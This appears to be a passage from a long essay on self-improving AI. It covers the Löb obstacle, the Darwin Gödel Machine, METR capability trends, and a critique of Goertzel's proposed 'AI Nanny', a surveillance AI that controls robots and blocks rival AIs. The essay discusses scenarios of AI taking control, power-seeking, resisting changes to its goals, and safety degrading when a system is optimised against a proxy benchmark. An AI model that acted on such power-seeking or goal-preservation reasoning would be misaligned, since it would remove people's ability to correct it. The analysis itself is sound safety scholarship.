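Simply letting the machine trust itself leads to a different failure. For example, an agent might want someone to press a button but not care when. It reasons that waiting does no harm, because its future self will either press the button or have proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Its future self reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

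Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite series of systems in which each can prove the next reliable, but only for certain kinds of statement, such as "the AI never destroys the world". This permits unlimited rewrites, but they could not extend the result to Gödel machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, and sketch some positive results for such agents. Using probabilities does not solve every problem, though, because Fallenstein and Soares cite a probabilistic system that puts off pressing the button in almost the same way.

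The obstacle is therefore serious for the machine Schmidhuber designed, but it is not an argument against self-improvement in general, because people learn and change their methods without first proving that their own reasoning is consistent.

### Testing instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed dropped the requirement of proof.

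The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines its test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Even weak agents stay in the archive, because they sometimes lead to better ones.

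After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. They also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%.

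One comparison bears on Chalmers' proportionality thesis. Progress tapered off quickly when the original agent did all the rewriting, but went further when improved agents did it. Better agents were thus better at producing good successors, at least over this range. The experiment does not show that progress accelerates or that it would continue for long.

The underlying language model also stayed the same, so all the gains came from the software around it. Zhang and colleagues left training a new model for future work. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

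Schmidhuber had used testing long before, in his "success-story algorithm", which let a program modify itself and then undid changes that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. In 2003 he called his later Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful than this algorithm. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more like the older algorithm.

Schmidhuber returned to testing as a co-author of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025). An agent that scores well today may not produce good descendants, so the system rates each agent by the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system must estimate it.

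### How much AI speeds up AI research

These experiments are small compared with the use of AI inside the companies that develop it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

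In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project cites as its main evidence an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. Everyone who wrote the update expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The METR results are stronger evidence than the forecast, which depends heavily on one laboratory. However, they measure performance on tasks, not the speed of research as a whole. Even so, Chalmers' timescale of a century now looks far too long for the first practical evidence of machines helping to build better machines.

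### Whose values survive?

A machine that can rewrite all its own code can also rewrite its goals. Schmidhuber's 2003 design allows this only if the machine first proves that the change is better according to its old utility function. A machine built to win at chess could therefore adopt a different goal only if it proved that doing so would help it win more games.

Awret gives a different impression in his introduction to the symposium, where he writes that Gödel machines "rewrite their value functions" and have an "evolving value system", and classes them as Kantian. In Chalmers' terms, a Kantian system can revise its values by reasoning, while a Humean system has values largely independent of its intelligence. Awret is right that the utility function can change, but the machine is much closer to the Humean type, because every change must be justified by the old function and the machine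 never evaluates whether its original goal was worth having.

The protection also disappears once testing replaces proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps whatever does well on a coding benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark misses something important, such as safety, the system could get worse in that respect with each generation. They found no harmful behaviour in their experiments. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a proof that a system's true performance can decline while it improves on a substitute measure, even if its goals never change.

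Schmidhuber did not think that protecting one machine's goals would protect people. In a passage of his own that he quoted in the interview, he wrote that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes practical code for a self-improving machine into which anyone can plug a utility function, users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which machines multiply, and he concluded that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good.

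The first part of this argument is plausible if such code becomes public, but people could choose not to publish it, which one reader of the interview called the obvious conclusion. Another saw a conflict between Schmidhuber's two predictions. If one machine could become vastly superhuman within days, it might take control before any rivals developed, preventing a long competition among many goals. The first machine's values would then matter enormously, which is a reason to work on making it friendly.

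The conclusion about morality doesn't follow in either case. Survivors may decide what people or machines later call good, but a group that exterminated its rivals would not have shown that doing so was right.

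## Should a limited AI hold back more powerful ones? Ben Goertzel's proposal

Schmidhuber expected self-improving machines with many different goals to compete until physics and resources determined which survived. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, looked for a way to postpone that competition. Chalmers had suggested that a decision not to go ahead was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) proposed that people could carry out that decision by building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that would stop anyone from creating a far more intelligent one.

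In Chalmers' terms the nanny is AI+, so his first two premises would come true, but the nanny would then keep AI+ from leading to AI++. Unlike a treaty, which lasts only while its members support it, the nanny would go on enforcing the decision after some people had changed their minds. It must also not build a more intelligent successor itself, because in Chalmers' argument machines can design the next generation as well as people can.

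The journal article covers both an AI nanny that prevents an intelligence explosion forever and one that delays it until people know how to make one go well. Goertzel had already described the temporary kind in his 2011 essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, which includes a design, an argument for building it and his replies to critics.

### The design

The nanny in the 2011 essay is perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. That falls short of AI++, but it is more than "mildly superhuman" suggests. The nanny has access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It controls a huge number of robots and has links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. It chooses the actions that it calculates will best achieve its goals, which its designers program in at the start:

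- a strong inhibition against changing these goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
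- a duty to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Chalmers divided ways of making AI safe into internal constraints, which shape a system's values, and external ones, which limit what it can do. As Awret notes, Goertzel wanted both. The nanny's own goals would constrain it internally, and it would act as an external constraint on every other AI.

Goertzel meant this as a rough outline, and it leaves the duty to hand over control unclear. "Within 200 years" seems to allow an early handover, but he accepts that if someone worked out how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, people would have to wait another 180. If nobody has worked it out after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again. But the goal as he lists it has no such exception, so a nanny that followed it would hand the world to a more intelligent AI whether or not anyone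 knew that AI to be safe. A safety test would make more sense than a date, and Goertzel does mention that a relaunched nanny might have a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

### The argument for building one

Goertzel arrived at the nanny by rejecting the alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this. Others wanted to give up far more. Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Yudkowsky wanted to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would reliably keep human-friendly goals while it improved itself, but Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to do this.

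His argument for the nanny has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people need less intelligence and fewer resources to do great damage.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably lead to a good intelligence explosion.
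5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a value judgement, and it rules out the permanent nanny that the journal article allows. The other four are empirical, and Goertzel considered each likely but not certain. He concluded that trying to build a nanny is "probably a good idea".

Even if each of Goertzel's four premises is likely, it may not be likely that all four are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They are probably not independent, since the first three all describe technology advancing faster than people can control it, so the true figure should be higher. Goertzel still doesn't give enough support for the word "probably."

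A more serious problem is that all five premises could be true and the nanny could still be a bad idea, because none of them concerns the chance that the nanny itself goes wrong. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a nanny and 5% with one that works. If the nanny has a probability q of causing a catastrophe itself, the total risk with a nanny is

q + (1 − q) × 0.05

This is below 30% only if q is below about 26%. Goertzel told critics that the nanny need only be better than the alternatives. That is the right standard, but his premises do not establish that the nanny meets it.

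Goertzel later said that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He made the remark in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. He was talking about people who might want to halt AGI research, but a nanny would stop everyone else's projects, so it too should need an ironclad argument.

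Goertzel described himself as a rebel who hates bosses and bureaucracies, and said that his proposed nanny irritated him. He compared it to government, which he also found odious but necessary, and wrote that at 22 he would have been too idealistic to propose it. He called the essay a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and asked readers for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

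### Replies to critics

Some critics said that a nanny would require a world government. Goertzel partly agreed. He thought that either one party would have to install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. He expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders understood the risks. He did not discuss the danger that acting alone could provoke an attack. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, warn that a country planning to use its AI to shut down everyone else's would give its rivals a reason to strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

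Another worry was that the developers might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel answered that they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor deterrent, because honest developers could also be suspected, and they would have no password to give up. His other suggestion, to make the project open, international and democratic, is more sensible.

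Goertzel had no full answer to the problem of misread goals. The nanny is supposed to listen when people tell it that it has misunderstood, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He therefore wanted people to become familiar with its behavior before giving it much power, which would catch only the mistakes that show up early. He replied only "Oops" to the suggestion that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo.

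Critics also cited Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any advanced AI will try to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals. Goertzel said that this reasoning was mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar power, which the nanny would not have. Muehlhauser disagreed when they discussed the argument in 2012. He said that an intelligent system makes plans, and that for a wide range of goals a good plan includes getting resources and working around obstacles, even without competitors. Goertzel replied that "a wide range" of goals need not include the ones that careful engineers would choose.

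Muehlhauser was right that the argument does not depend on competition. But Goertzel's design gives the nanny power from the start and has it block anything that threatens its goals, so whether it would seek power matters less than whether it would give power up. If it really has the goal of handing over control, it has a reason to do so, and the handover then depends on that goal staying in place.

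Goertzel's statements are hard to reconcile. In 2011 he saw no reason why the nanny would change its goals, and said that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. In the 2012 exchange he argued that a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi would very likely end up with some "less idiotic goal". If intelligence can lead a system to drop a goal its designers chose, a nanny might also come to reject the rule against becoming more intelligent. Goertzel could reply that the nanny's goals are not idiotic and that its intelligence is limited, but he would still have to explain which goals are stable and why.

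### Would it arrive in time?

Chalmers found the proposal very interesting but raised a worry that Goertzel had not considered. A nanny must be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it has to do everything the ordinary AI does and also act as a nanny. By the time somebody builds a nanny at level n, somebody else will probably have built an ordinary AI at level n + 1, making the nanny obsolete. A reader had made a similar point in a comment on the 2011 essay, calling the race between a nanny and a rival AGI "a real coin toss".

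To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary level 1 AI takes 20 years to build and each further level takes 4 more. Suppose also that turning an AI of any level into a nanny takes an extra 6 years, including the surveillance, robots and testing this involves.

| Level | Ordinary AI | Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 20 | year 26 |
| 2 | year 24 | year 30 |
| 3 | year 28 | year 34 |

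The level-1 nanny is ready in year 26, two years after the ordinary level-2 AI. Building a level-2 nanny instead doesn't help, because it would also be ready two years after an ordinary level-3 AI. The nanny is ready in time only if the extra work takes less than the 4 years between levels.

An intelligence explosion would make this harder by shortening the time between levels. If the 4 years became 2 and then 1, an ordinary AI would reach level 3 in year 26, just as the level-1 nanny was ready. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) predicted that the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming change would be significantly less than 16 years.

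A nanny that already controlled the world's robots and cameras would not necessarily lose to a rival one level more intelligent. Goertzel told critics that it would supervise human inventors as easily as a clever person supervises a room full of chimps. But this argument applies only to AIs that people try to build after the nanny is in charge, and Chalmers was worried about AIs that exist before then.

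Goertzel's fourth premise does not help either. In it, he compares the nanny with a superintelligence that is very likely to be safe, whereas Chalmers compares it with an AI that nobody has tried to constrain. Both can be right, because an unconstrained AI may be the easiest of the three to build and a safe superintelligence the hardest, with the nanny in between. In a race, the unconstrained AI could then still arrive before the nanny.

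Chalmers suggested one possible solution, a worldwide nanny project with far more resources than any other. If it worked twice as fast as everyone else, it would have its level-1 nanny in year 13, seven years before the first ordinary AI elsewhere. However, he doubted that coordination on this scale was feasible, and he warned that one rogue breakaway project could leave things worse than if nobody had tried. He did not say how, but the example suggests that someone could leave with a copy of the AI before it was constrained. The fast project would have an unconstrained level-1 AI by year 10 and would need three more years to turn it into a nanny. Anyone who took a copy in that time would have a powerful AI a decade before it would otherwise have existed.

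In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) give further reasons to doubt that countries would coordinate, arguing that governments are unlikely to ban AGI. Before an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for a breakthrough that makes human-level AI look imminent, governments could not tell dangerous research from useful software. Afterwards, the benefits would be too obvious for a ban, negotiations would move more slowly than the technology, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might be worse than none, because it would move the research to countries that cared less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt recommend developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

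Unlike a ban, a joint nanny project offers countries a share in something valuable as well as asking them to hold back, which might help. But they would still have to stop their own companies from going further in the meantime, and Goertzel's first premise is that nobody can stop technology from advancing. Greater confidence in that premise therefore strengthens Chalmers' objection.

### Is a safe nanny easier than a safe superintelligence?

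Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon disputed the fourth premise. As Turchin and colleagues summarise the objection, making a nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If so, people who could build a safe nanny would not need one for long, because they would already be close to knowing how to build a safe superintelligence.

In 2011 Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that the nanny would be harder to build than a more powerful AI, as "wholly implausible". He said that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself raises deep philosophical and technical problems, and that nobody can be sure what something massively more intelligent than its makers will do. A nanny, in his view, is "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project.

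This is a good reason to think the nanny is easier, but not that it is much easier. Because it does not rapidly improve itself, its designers can put off having to trust a more intelligent successor until the handover. They still have to specify what they want, get the system to interpret it correctly, and make sure it accepts correction while it controls the world. At the nanny's level of intelligence, a mistake in any of these could be disastrous. Turchin and colleagues likewise think that a nanny as far above people as people are above apes would pose the same control problems as any other powerful AI. A weaker one might be safer, if it were clever enough to control research but people could still control it.

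Goertzel thought that turning an AGI into a nanny would be fairly easy if it had explicit goals, like his own OpenCog, but conceded that it might be a serious problem if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented things. He expected the explicit kind to come first. Today's leading systems are instead neural networks, and their developers have to train them towards the behaviour they want because they cannot simply write in a list of goals. The harder case therefore now looks like the relevant one.

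By 2015 Goertzel was less worried about superintelligence in general. In his review of Bostrom's book he wrote that the arguments for existential risk have some logical foundation, but that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discuss the worst cases as if they were likely rather than just possible. He thought the dangers they describe come mainly from "reward-maximizers", systems that pursue the highest score on some fixed measure. He was more hopeful about "open-ended" intelligence, which keeps reorganising itself as its surroundings change. His own AI nanny looks risky by this standard, since it has fixed goals and does whatever it calculates will best achieve them.

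### Weaker nannies and agreements to wait

Turchin and colleagues distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. The nanny still attracts interest despite its problems because a safe AI in one laboratory does nothing about an unsafe one in another. Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups: preventing advanced AI altogether, using the first powerful AI to stop any others, relying on many AIs to police one another, and having people merge with AI. Goertzel's nanny belongs to the second group.

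They also described less ambitious nannies. The simplest was a surveillance network with little intelligence that would enforce a ban on self-improving systems. Another was a network of specialised AIs that would act as a police force. A third was a large AI that would depend more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning, and an international project like the particle physics laboratory CERN would build it. They worried that it might soon be too late for such a project, since many large companies already had their own.

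The simplest version, which amounts to an international agreement with better inspection, largely avoids Chalmers' objection because people could build it before anyone reached AI+. But it would be little use against an AI+ that already existed, and people would have to make the difficult decisions themselves.

Recent proposals for delay also rely on human agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tying the end of the delay to these conditions is more sensible than Goertzel's 200 years. In November 2026 the British government called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle would rule out Goertzel's nanny, which controls much of the world's machinery and resists changes to its goals.

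An agreement still needs enforcement. Goertzel and Pitt thought that monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible, but Turchin and colleagues pointed out that chip factories are rare and conspicuous. They counted about 200, each costing billions of dollars. Closing them would stop the supply of new computers, although the existing ones might already be enough to build a dangerous AI. They thought that a UN agency able to enforce a ban would amount to a world government for AI, and that countries might accept one only after a spectacular accident.
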